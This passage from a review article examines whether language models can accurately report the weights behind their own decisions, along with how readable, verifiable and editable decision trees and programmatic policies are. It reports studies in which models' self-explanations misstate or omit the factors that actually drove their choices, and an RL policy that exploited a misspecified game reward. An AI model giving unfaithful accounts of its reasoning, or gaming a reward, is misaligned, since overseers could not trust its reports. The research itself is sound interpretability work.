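Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They wanted preferences that a model couldn't guess from common sense, so they invented 100 agents, each with its own kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each agent had five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers used these weights to calculate 50 choices per agent, then trained both models on the 5,000 examples. The training text never included the weights.

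Each model then made 50 new choices per agent, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights it was using. In separate conversations, they showed the model ten more choices per agent and asked only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The model couldn't infer its weights from its own choices because these conversations didn't include them.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
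|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and fitted weights | .84 | .87 |
| Original model's reports and the trained model's fitted weights | .10 | −.01 |
| Trained model's reports and its own fitted weights | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

The original models, which hadn't seen the 5,000 choices, could hardly guess the weights, so the trained models' reports must depend on something they learned from the choices. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

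This training also helped with 100 new agents whose preferences the models had to generate, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The starting correlations are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about cereal can shape both the choices and the reports. For comparison, the highest correlation found in studies of people is about .80.

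### What a correlation leaves unsaid

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the reported weights lead to the same decision. In this invented example, no reported weight is off by more than 10 points:

| Attribute | A minus B | Actual weight | Contribution | Reported weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +0.5 | 80 | +40 | 70 | +35 |
| Ceiling height | +0.2 | −40 | −8 | −45 | −9 |
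| Natural light | −0.3 | 60 | −18 | 65 | −19.5 |
| Quiet | −0.2 | 30 | −6 | 35 | −7 |
| Walkability | +0.1 | −70 | −7 | −75 | −7.5 |
| Total | | | +1 | | −8 |

The actual weights favour A and the reported weights favour B, although the two lists correlate at .995. This choice is close, and the two lists would agree on most choices that are not. But a correlation is also unaffected by any error that shifts all the weights equally. If the model reported every weight 20 points too low, the correlation would be 1, and the total would be −5, which again favours B.

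A rough conversion shows what such correlations mean for predicting choices. If the weights average about zero and the differences between options are random, two lists with correlation r pick the same option in a share of cases equal to

1 − arccos(r)/π

with the angle in radians. That gives about 68% for a correlation of .54 and 77% for .75, where a coin toss would give 50%. Someone who used even the better reports to predict the model's choices would be wrong almost a quarter of the time. Some of this gap is probably measurement error, since 50 choices give only an estimate of the actual weights.

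### Good decisions, then good reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on the open-weight Qwen3 models. They trained the models only on choices and measured both decisions and reports during training. The largest model could apply the rule accurately long before it could state it. Early in training, its fitted weights correlated at .82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated at only .25 with its fitted weights. Later, these correlations rose to .92 and .83.

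The smaller models learned to decide about as well but never learned to report accurately. In two of them, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports correlated negatively with the choices, so these models tended to report liking what they avoided. Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain this. In a single run where they let the largest model reason before answering, its early reports were much better.

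Where in the network a model learns its preferences seems to affect how accurately it reports them. When the researchers switched off their added training layer by layer, the version that reported accurately relied on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate version did. They then took a 14-billion-parameter model that reported badly and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which made its reports markedly more accurate. Training only later layers didn't have this effect. A plausible reason is that the part of the model that puts preferences into words can use only information computed before it runs.

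### Self-monitoring or a stored fact

A model's report about itself can be accurate without coming from the process it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to, not because it inspected its own architecture. Similarly, training on Macbeth's choices could give a model both a habit of choosing small condos and a separate stored fact that Macbeth dislikes large ones. The report would match the choices only because both came from the same training. If later training changed the habit but not the fact, the report would no longer match the choices.

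Plunkett and colleagues say openly that they did not test whether their models were looking inward. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose two conditions for calling a report introspective:

- The report must depend on something inside the model that the input alone doesn't reveal.
- The report must come from a representation of the model's own processing, and not just from the ordinary processing itself.

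They consider Plunkett's study the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. It does well on the first condition, since nobody could guess random weights from the prompt. It may not meet the second, because a model could produce the same reports by looking up a stored fact. The weights are also lasting traits, so reporting them correctly doesn't show that a model can observe how it reached a particular decision.

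Singh and colleagues re-ran other experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, models predicted labels computed from their own internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In another, researchers added the activity pattern for a concept to a model and asked whether it noticed. Two open models often detected the change, but they also reported tampering when a prompt merely told them they were obsessed with the concept. They may have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever its cause. These results are a reason for caution about introspection in general, but neither experiment involved decision weights.

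Atkinson and colleagues looked more directly for a link between choosing and reporting. If both use the same stored preferences, the same parts of the network should matter for both. They made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For each model, they scored how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

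They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is evidence against the reports coming from a stored fact wholly separate from the choices. It doesn't establish self-monitoring in Singh's sense, since both tasks could draw on one store of preferences without the model representing its own processing. The test also can't show how an individual model produces its reports, because the two groups overlap. An accurate reporter with a low similarity might produce its reports through a process separate from its choices.

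Training a model to report better could weaken the link between its reports and its decision process. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training on self-reports taught models to rely on signals that merely correlate with the internal quantity being reported, which they call *causal bypass*. Training on deliberately altered internal values made the reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data. Plunkett's second round of training used the ordinary method, so the rise from .54 to .74 may not reflect better access to the decision process.

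### Preferences that nobody instilled

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four families of models choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A logistic regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, so the models were following a fairly regular rule. But the attribute they named matched the one that had the most influence in the regression in only 61.0% of cases.

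Part of this mismatch comes from the comparison itself. In about a fifth of cases the regression predicts the wrong option, so its main driver favours the option the model rejected. Other cases are near-ties between two attributes. When Freedman and Toni compared the named attribute with the main driver of the choice the model actually made, the two differed in 42.0% of the closest cases and 11.0% of the clearest. Even agreement isn't strong evidence of self-knowledge, because the chosen option usually beats its rival on only one or two attributes, and naming one of those at random would be right more than half the time.

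A more telling test used 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the one the regression identified as driving the choice. Removing the regression's attribute from the prompt changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models don't always answer the same question the same way, but this affects both figures equally. In such cases, the regression is usually the better guide to what affects the decision.

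*Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) found a similar gap by removing inputs one at a time and comparing the effects with the model's own ranking of their importance. The two rankings often differed even when the model's predictions were accurate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the better cases, the rank correlation was 0.25.

The gap has legal consequences when the attribute is protected. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) had five models judge 1,000 loan applicants from an old German data set, and fitted weights to the models' decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases. When Claude was given the bank's historical weights to follow, that attribute made up only 0.03 of its fitted weights, compared with 0.13 of the bank's. Without the bank's weights, Claude's share was 0.15, so the label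 is less clearly wrong there. An auditor who read only the labels could look for discrimination in the wrong place. GPT-5.2's explanation of the car's behaviour has the opposite fault, which is more worrying because the explanation leaves out an attribute that seems to have decided the outcome.

### Following a rule from the prompt

A user can also supply the rule and ask the model to apply it. The prompt then contains an explicit decision function, but how closely the output follows it still depends on the network.

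Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with thresholds on probabilities. One task was to decide whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. They expressed each threshold in three equivalent ways, for example:

- Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as a needless screening.
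- Accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

A bet that wins four units with probability p and otherwise loses one is worth taking if its expected value, 4p − (1 − p), is above zero, which means p is above 20%. The thresholds ranged from 5% to 33.3%. The other tasks were finding the werewolf in a party game and forecasting survey experiments.

To find the threshold a model really used, Smolin and Wilder inferred its degree of belief z in each case from its answers to 16 different prompts. They then fitted

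log-odds of acting = a + b × log(z / (1 − z))

The model switches where the right-hand side is zero. If a and b were both 1.5, for instance, it would switch at a belief of about 27%, even if its instructions specified 20%.

Of the three models whose thresholds are shown, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, followed the instructions most closely and was largely unaffected by the wording. Weaker models departed further from them, and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet. For the best of the nine models in the study, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. So a capable model's stated probability, together with the threshold in its prompt, can be a good guide to what it will do, though these rules have only one number to apply.

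Weller and Barkett gave models a longer rule that described each attribute as a strong, moderate or weak indicator, based on the organisation's past decisions. With the bank's rule, the models' average weight share for the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But the share for foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models and rose in none, although the bank had relied on that status. The models may have resisted a discriminatory rule. They may also be bad at adopting rules of this kind, since their accuracy on this task was near chance throughout. The same kind of instruction worked much better for several models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Whichever explanation is right, the bank couldn't tell from its prompt which parts of the rule the models were following.

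### A reported function and an executed one

Ordinary software can apply a rule exactly, and *RLIE* (2025) measured the difference this makes. A language model writes up to ten rules in plain words, such as "tweets with stronger emotional language are more likely to be retweeted", and judges whether each one applies to a given text. A logistic regression learns how much each rule should count. Either the regression or the language model can then combine the rules into a decision. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2.

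| What makes the final decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The formula | 73.5% |
| The language model, given the rules | 70.8% |
| The language model, given the rules and weights | 68.6% |
| The language model, given the rules, weights and the formula's answer | 71.7% |

Giving the language model the exact weights made it less accurate here, and it did worse than the formula even when it was given the formula's answer. The formula was also usually the best with two other models. However, running the formula makes only the last step explicit, because an opaque network still judges whether a tweet is emotional.

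*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for financial decisions. In one set-up, the language model interprets a written policy. In the other, code outside the model enforces some of the limits. For example, if a transaction exceeds $1 million and its risk score is above 0.7, the code escalates the case before it reaches the model. Such rules settled 32.7% of cases in one test condition, so compliance with the policy in those cases did not depend on the model.

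In the condo example, the same step would produce a short program that applies the reported weights and chooses B. Anyone could verify that choice by adding up five numbers. But the model itself would have chosen A, so the program would be a new policy that needs its own tests.

A model's explanation of the code it writes can also be wrong. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked language models to write risk-prediction programs for settings such as child welfare, where earlier decisions affect the outcomes in the data. Some models mentioned this problem in their explanations but did nothing about it in the code. Readers can find that omission by reading the code, but when a model only reports its rule, they have to check the rule against the model's decisions.

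## Whether people can read, check and edit the function

When an explicit function makes the decisions itself, nobody has to check it against a model's behaviour, but this helps only people who can read the function. Many papers assume that people can read it because it is a tree or a formula.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questioned this assumption and separated three properties that people may have in mind when they call a model transparent:

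- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the learning procedure, for example well enough to prove that it always arrives at the same solution.

Simulatability can refer to the effort of working out one decision or to the size of the whole function. The two can be very different, since a tree with 1,023 tests may need only 10 for any one decision. Lipton argues that trees, rule lists and linear models are not inherently readable, because a deep tree or a long rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

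Other papers use the same words differently. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) calls a model algorithmically transparent if mathematical tools can analyse it, so the term describes the finished function rather than the learning procedure. It also argues that its trees, which have one-variable tests and a linear formula in each leaf, stay decomposable however large they grow. That is true in Lipton's sense, but a large tree is still hard to read in full.

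### Three hard cases

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal copied the policies of simulated drones into decision trees with about 1,800 tests each. The trees are 15 levels deep, so a person needs at most 15 tests to work out one move. At five seconds per test, one move takes up to 75 seconds, and one drone's 200-step episode takes up to about four hours. Reading every test once would take two and a half hours, and nobody could keep them all in mind.

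The individual tests are mostly easy to understand. The most common one, 18% of them, concerns the distance to the nearest target. Under 3% use the network's attention weights, which come from a lookup table copied from the network. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract only the branches that lead to collision-prone decisions. These branches have 8 to 15 nodes, and a person can read them but has to trust the software that picked them out.

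A linear boundary with eight inputs has the opposite problem. The Lunar Lander copy that picks the highest of four scores has only 36 numbers, and anyone with a calculator can work out its action in a few minutes. But the coefficients are easy to misread. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a smaller policy of the same kind for Mountain Car:

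    push left  =  0.575 + 0.969 × position - 30.830 × velocity
    don't push = -0.630 - 0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity
    push right =  0.054 - 0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity

Only the differences between the actions' scores affect the decision. Adding 100 × velocity to all three scores would change every velocity coefficient without changing any decision. At position −0.5, "don't push" scores highest only above a velocity of about 0.067, close to the maximum of 0.07. Yet it has the largest positive coefficient for velocity, which might lead a reader to conclude that the car coasts whenever it moves right at a good speed. With four actions, there are six pairs of scores to compare, each with eight differences between coefficients.

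A coefficient's meaning also depends on which other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

The third case is a short program whose inputs come from a neural detector. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced INTERPRETER, which copies a neural policy into a short Python program. Its program for the Atari game Pong has a handful of tests on named quantities such as "Ball.y", the ball's vertical position, so a person can run it in their head. INTERPRETER took the positions from the console's memory, but several similar systems get them from a neural network that detects objects in the image. In those systems, "Ball.y" would mean the height at which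 the detector places the ball. If the detector mistook another object for the ball, the paddle would go to the wrong place, and a reader couldn't find the reason in the program's text.

Even well-understood inputs can be combined into tests that mean nothing. INTERPRETER's tests may subtract one input from another. This works well in Pong, where "Player.y − Ball.y" is a distance. But Kohler and colleagues also used it to copy an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The resulting program makes exactly the same decisions as the expert but is much harder to read than the expert's rule. It uses tests such as "nitrogen − days since planting < −17.5", which subtracts days from an amount of nitrogen and gives a quantity with no meaning in agronomy.

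None of these functions was learned in a fully transparent way. Fitting a tree or a linear score to labelled examples is well understood, but the labels usually came from a neural network trained by trial and error, and understanding the fitting doesn't explain why the network output those actions.

### What people manage in experiments

In a user study in Silva and colleagues' 2019 paper on differentiable trees, participants used a decision tree, a rule list or a neural network to work out which action a CartPole policy would take. The tree and the list were more interpretable than the network, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The comparison favoured the tree and the list, because using the network meant calculating its output by hand.

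The study in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* had 30 participants, all with training in reinforcement learning. They saw states from the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man along with a decision tree, and had to infer the tree's action. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, and after four trials each participant rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The ReShap study by Qian and colleagues repeated this design with 50 participants.

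This tests only whether people can follow a path through a tree. In one ReShap example, feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, which is below 1.97, and feature 11 is 11.71, which is below 20.08, so the reader goes left twice and arrives at action 7. A participant can do this perfectly even though the features have no known meaning. The SILVER paper concludes that the method substantially improves human understanding, but participants worked with only one kind of readable policy, so their understanding of it can't be compared with their understanding of another kind. They also rated only one tree, so the trust scores can't show whether people trust good trees more than bad ones.

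In INTERPRETER's user study, nineteen machine learning practitioners compared four kinds of Pong policy, rating each from 0 to 10 on how well they could see what mattered, follow the decision, check the reasons and make corrections. INTERPRETER's program got the highest ratings, though one of its rivals was a set of polynomials with dozens of coefficients. Participants were told that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and they never had to predict an action or find a fault. The ratings therefore measure how readable the policies look, which may determine whether an engineer starts reading one, but they are little evidence of what the engineer would learn from it.

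The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) had two kinds of multiple-choice questions. Some asked for a formula's output, and others asked how the formula behaves as one variable moves through a range. The second kind is a better test because it is closer to what an editor or auditor needs to know.

Noticing mistakes is harder still. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw only its predictions. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at predicting its output, but they were no more inclined to follow its advice. When the model made a large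 mistake on an unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded them.

This is the most worrying result for explicit functions, because finding mistakes is one of the main reasons to want them. But the participants were making quick estimates of prices. An engineer with a day to examine a controller may do better, though none of these studies tested that.

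### Running time in place of readers

Human studies are slow and expensive, and each covers only a few policies. Kohler and colleagues (2025) proposed two substitutes that a computer can measure. The time a policy takes to compute one action stands in for the effort of working out a decision by hand, and the size of its code in bytes stands in for the effort of reading the whole policy. These correspond to Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 policies by distillation, including linear functions, trees and small neural networks, and applied both measures to a selection of them.

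Raw running times are misleading because they depend on the software. In the INTERPRETER experiments, a Pong policy took about 204 microseconds per action as a tree in a standard software library, and about 10 as plain Python code translated directly from such a tree. The 2025 method therefore "unfolds" every policy before measuring it, writing out each multiplication, addition and comparison as a separate step in plain Python. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same measurements regardless of their size.

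With unfolding, trees scored as more readable than neural networks when measured by running time, but a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by code size. Both results fit what Lipton had argued. The running-time result also agrees with older user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations.

The number of calculations and the code size don't capture whether a person can understand what the variables mean. Renaming "velocity" to "feature 13" makes a function much harder to understand but doesn't change the number of calculations. Shortening every name to one letter would count as an improvement by code size. A person can also take shortcuts, such as skipping any inputs of the Lunar Lander function that are zero, while the unfolded program multiplies them all.

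The measures also depend heavily on the task. When Kohler and colleagues tried to predict running time from properties of the environments, the number of inputs accounted for 81% of the predictive importance. Running time and code size are useful for ruling out functions too long for anyone to read, but they don't show that a short one is understandable. Kohler and colleagues didn't test either measure against people reading the same policies.

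### Proving properties of a tree

Software can check some things that people can't. For example, a solver can check whether a Lunar Lander policy ever pushes towards the ground when the craft is already close to it. The solver either finds a state where this happens or proves that there is none in the specified range, even among states that no test has tried.

Farooq and Iqbal asked about whole episodes, which is harder. Their drones move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, exchange messages and try to catch three targets within 200 steps. The procedure has four steps:

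1. Record 100,000 decisions by the neural policies and fit a tree for each drone.
2. Translate the tests into whole-number arithmetic for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely events are in a model with random transitions. On a grid, for instance, "distance ≤ 3.5" is the same as "squared distance ≤ 12".
3. Make each leaf slightly unreliable. The drone takes the leaf's action with a measured probability, 94% on average, and otherwise takes a random different one.
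4. Calculate the probability of a collision for each pair of drones and add these up. The sum can overstate the total probability but never understate it.

Deeper trees match the network better, with diminishing gains:

| Depth of tree | Tests per drone | Same action as the network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | at most 1,023 | 91.2% |
| 12 | at most 4,095 | 95.4% |
| 15 | about 1,800 | 97.9% |
| 20 | about 4,200 | 98.3% |

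Farooq and Iqbal used depth 15 because depth 20 took 71% longer for little benefit. With five drones, the model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The next table compares some of the calculated probabilities with simulations of the original networks over 10,000 episodes.

| Event | Requirement | Tree, calculated | Network, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
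| Violating the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping a safe distance throughout | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Catching at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Catching all three targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The calculation doesn't cover the network, because the network acts differently in 2.1% of cases and any of those could be the one that causes a crash. Farooq and Iqbal give a general bound:

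collision probability of network ≤ collision probability of tree + steps × disagreement rate

With 200 steps, this is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. It would guarantee the 1% limit only if the tree and the network disagreed on at most one decision in about 29,000.

The simulations suggest that the safety results for the trees carry over to the networks. Only 7% of the disagreements between the two occurred with another drone within two cells, which helps explain why their collision figures are so close. But simulating a network is ordinary testing and needs no tree. The proof would be much more useful if the trees, rather than the networks, flew the drones.

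Even then, the result would rest on estimates, because when PRISM examines a pair of drones, statistical models fitted to 1,000 recorded runs stand in for the other drones. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in these models could add up to 1.68 percentage points in the worst case. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, although they state that the total would stay well below it. The worst case is very pessimistic, and simulations of seven drones gave a collision probability of 0.38%, but this is statistical evidence that the limit holds, not a proof. The results also assume random starting positions, so they don't apply to drones that start in a cluster.

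A person still has to decide what to prove, and people are bad at judging whether a formal requirement is adequate. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 participants sets of rules for a robot playing capture the flag and asked whether a robot that followed them would always win. Participants saw the rules as logical formulas, text or decision trees, and were right about 45% of the time whatever the format. They tended to approve rules that didn't work, and those who knew formal methods were often overconfident. A reviewer could therefore easily accept a correct proof of the wrong requirement.

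### Three edits

Changing a function is a more practical test of readability than explaining it, because the result shows whether the editor understood enough.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of an additive model on screen. One example is a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. Physicians know that this risk rises gradually between the ages of 81 and 87, but the model's age curve did not follow that pattern. A physician can use the tool to select this stretch and replace it with a gradual rise.

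Suppose the edit raises the contribution of age 84 from 0.4 to 0.6 (illustrative numbers). That multiplies the predicted odds of death for every 84-year-old by e^0.2, or about 1.22, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes about 12%. Predictions for 70-year-olds don't change, so it is easy to see which patients the edit affects.

INTERPRETER's edit to the Atari game Seaquest fixes a problem with the reward. According to the game's manual, the player's submarine should rescue divers, but the game gives no points for picking one up, and it does give points for shooting enemies. The neural policy therefore learned to shoot and didn't bring the divers to the surface, and the program copied from it did the same. Kohler and colleagues added two lines at the top:

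    if diver_0.x > 0:
        return "UP"

The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% before. Retraining the network would have required a new reward and many more games.

The problem in Pong was harder to notice. The computer opponent follows the ball so closely that the vertical positions of its paddle and the ball are 99.9% correlated. A policy can therefore play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues had discovered this habit in neural policies by changing the game so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which made many policies fail. In INTERPRETER's program, the habit is visible in one of the six tests:

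    if Ball.x <= 0.05:
        if Enemy.y <= 0.25:
            return "LEFT"
        else:
            return "RIGHT"

"LEFT" moves the paddle down and "RIGHT" moves it up. Kohler and colleagues replaced "Enemy.y" with "Ball.y". The edited program played equally well in the normal game and no longer got worse when the opponent stood still. The earlier fix was to hide the opponent and train a new network.

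The researchers already knew what to look for. Someone reading the program for the first time might well accept that a Pong player should take the opponent's position into account. The edit shows that a short program makes a known fault easy to find and fix, but not that readers would discover the fault themselves.

### How an editor learns of side effects

The text of a function shows where an edit applies. In the Pong program, the changed test matters only when the ball is in one part of the court and the paddle isn't far out of line with it. In Seaquest, the new lines come before everything else, so whenever their condition holds, the submarine goes up and the program skips the rest of its code, including all the tests for dodging sharks and every action that fires. A reader can see this immediately, but has to play the game to find out how many points or lives the edit loses, which the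 share of divers saved doesn't measure.

Changing one decision can also lead a policy into situations it rarely encountered before. The submarine now spends more time near the surface, where parts of the program that hardly mattered before may determine the outcome. Comparing the old and new programs on recorded states would not reveal this, so the editor has to run the new program in the environment.

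For one-off predictions, GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy during the edit and shows the characteristics of the patients whose predictions change, so an editor can notice, for instance, that most of them are women. It also keeps a history in which editors can explain and undo their changes.

However, accuracy on old data can be misleading. Lipton describes another pneumonia model, which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. This was correct for the recorded patients, because doctors had treated those with asthma more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care would have endangered patients with asthma by giving them less treatment. Removing asthma's lowering effect on predicted risk makes the model safer for this purpose, but would probably reduce its measured accuracy. After this edit, other inputs correlated with asthma could still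 lower the predicted risk.

Pong has the same difficulty. The faulty and corrected programs score equally well in the normal game, so playing more normal games would not reveal the fault or confirm the repair. Doing either required a game in which the ball and the opponent's paddle move separately. An editor who suspects that a function relies on the wrong input needs test cases where the right and wrong inputs disagree, and has to create them if the data contain none.

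Software can recheck properties that someone has already written down each time the function is edited. Checking the 18 drone requirements takes 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven, so it can run overnight. Coding agents that revise game-playing programs similarly rerun their tests after each change, but both methods catch only the side effects that someone thought to specify.

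## Whether explicit functions cost performance or generalise better

The case for preferring explicit functions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For many tasks, a readable function performs about as well as an opaque one.
2. People can work out from a readable function what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried.
3. Simple functions hold up better when conditions change.
4. Therefore, anyone who wants to use an opaque policy needs to justify it.

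The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of the claim about performance and of the conclusion, and she applies both mainly to decisions about people. The claim about changed conditions comes from research on policies written as programs.

### How often a simple function is good enough

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected to using an opaque model for a decision such as bail and then fitting a second model to explain it. The second model has to be wrong in some cases, because otherwise it could replace the first. Even where the two models agree, they may rely on different inputs.

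Rudin's main claim is that the opaque model is usually unnecessary. When each input has a clear meaning, neural networks and large collections of trees often predict no better than a short rule list or a simple formula. One example predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

    if age is 18-20 and sex is male: predict arrest
    else if age is 21-23 and prior offences are 2-3: predict arrest
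    else if prior offences are more than 3: predict arrest
    else: predict no arrest

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, and longer forms are more likely to contain errors. If people enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 facts contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

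However, COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and it is opaque because its developer keeps the formula secret. A credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO in 2018 is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it, but readable models predicted just as well, and an additive model won a prize. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpretable results helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

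Rudin explains such ties with the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which four people describe the same crime differently. The set contains every function f, among those under consideration, for which

error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ

where θ is a small tolerance. If many different functions fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, worked out when a simple function is likely to perform about as well as the best one. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 functions are good enough, meaning within a set tolerance of the best, and that 526 of the 100,000 are simple. If the simple functions are scattered at random among the rest, the chance that at least one is good enough is about 1 − 0.99⁵²⁶, or 99.5%. If only 0.1% are good enough, the same chance requires about 5,156 simple functions.

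The theorem's weak point is its assumption of random scattering, which Semenova and colleagues call artificial. For photographs, every short rule about pixel values could lie outside the set, even if many large networks lie inside it. The theorem also depends on each function's error over the whole population, which nobody can observe. As a practical check, they suggest running several different learning methods. If all of them perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a readable function is worth searching for.

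Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the argument for simple functions to noisy problems, where the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. If 30% of people with identical records are arrested again, predicting "no arrest" for all of them is right 70% of the time, and no function of those records can do better for that group. Extra complexity therefore can't improve accuracy much on such problems. In image recognition, by contrast, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so extra complexity can keep reducing errors. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language.

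Even on tables of data, readable functions often perform slightly worse than opaque models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap can still matter. If guessing has a 40% error rate and a complex model 10%, a simple model with 90% of that improvement has a 13% error rate, which means three extra mistakes for every ten the complex model makes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which readable models were only a little less accurate than opaque ones.

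The size of the loss also depends on which readable form people choose. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared readable methods on 216 data sets. For predicting numbers, Explainable Boosting Machines and formulas found by search did best, and linear models were among the worst. For yes-or-no predictions, most methods performed too similarly to give a stable ranking, as expected from the Rashomon argument. Methods that search for very short functions took much longer to train.

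*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, takes the opposing view that accuracy generally rises as models become harder to understand. Rudin has criticised a well-known chart of this trade-off because it wasn't based on data. The survey's claim is more plausible for complex tasks with many inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the narrower claim that additive models can compete with neural networks on tabular data, but decision trees can't beat neural networks on very large data sets with poorly defined features.

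### A theorem about mazes

Many control tasks have little or no noise, so Rudin's explanation doesn't carry over to them directly. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, offer a different argument for one kind of task. An agent moves step by step on a grid towards a known goal. Every step costs 1, and k box-shaped obstacles with sides parallel to the axes block the way. They prove that a decision tree can take a shortest path from any starting point, and that the depth it needs grows at most in proportion to

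log k + 2ᵈ

where d is the number of dimensions. Each test in the tree may use a weighted sum of the coordinates.

In two dimensions, the construction works like this:

1. Extend each side of each obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal.
2. These lines cut the maze into rectangles. No obstacle covers only part of a rectangle, so an agent in a free one can walk straight to any of its four corners.
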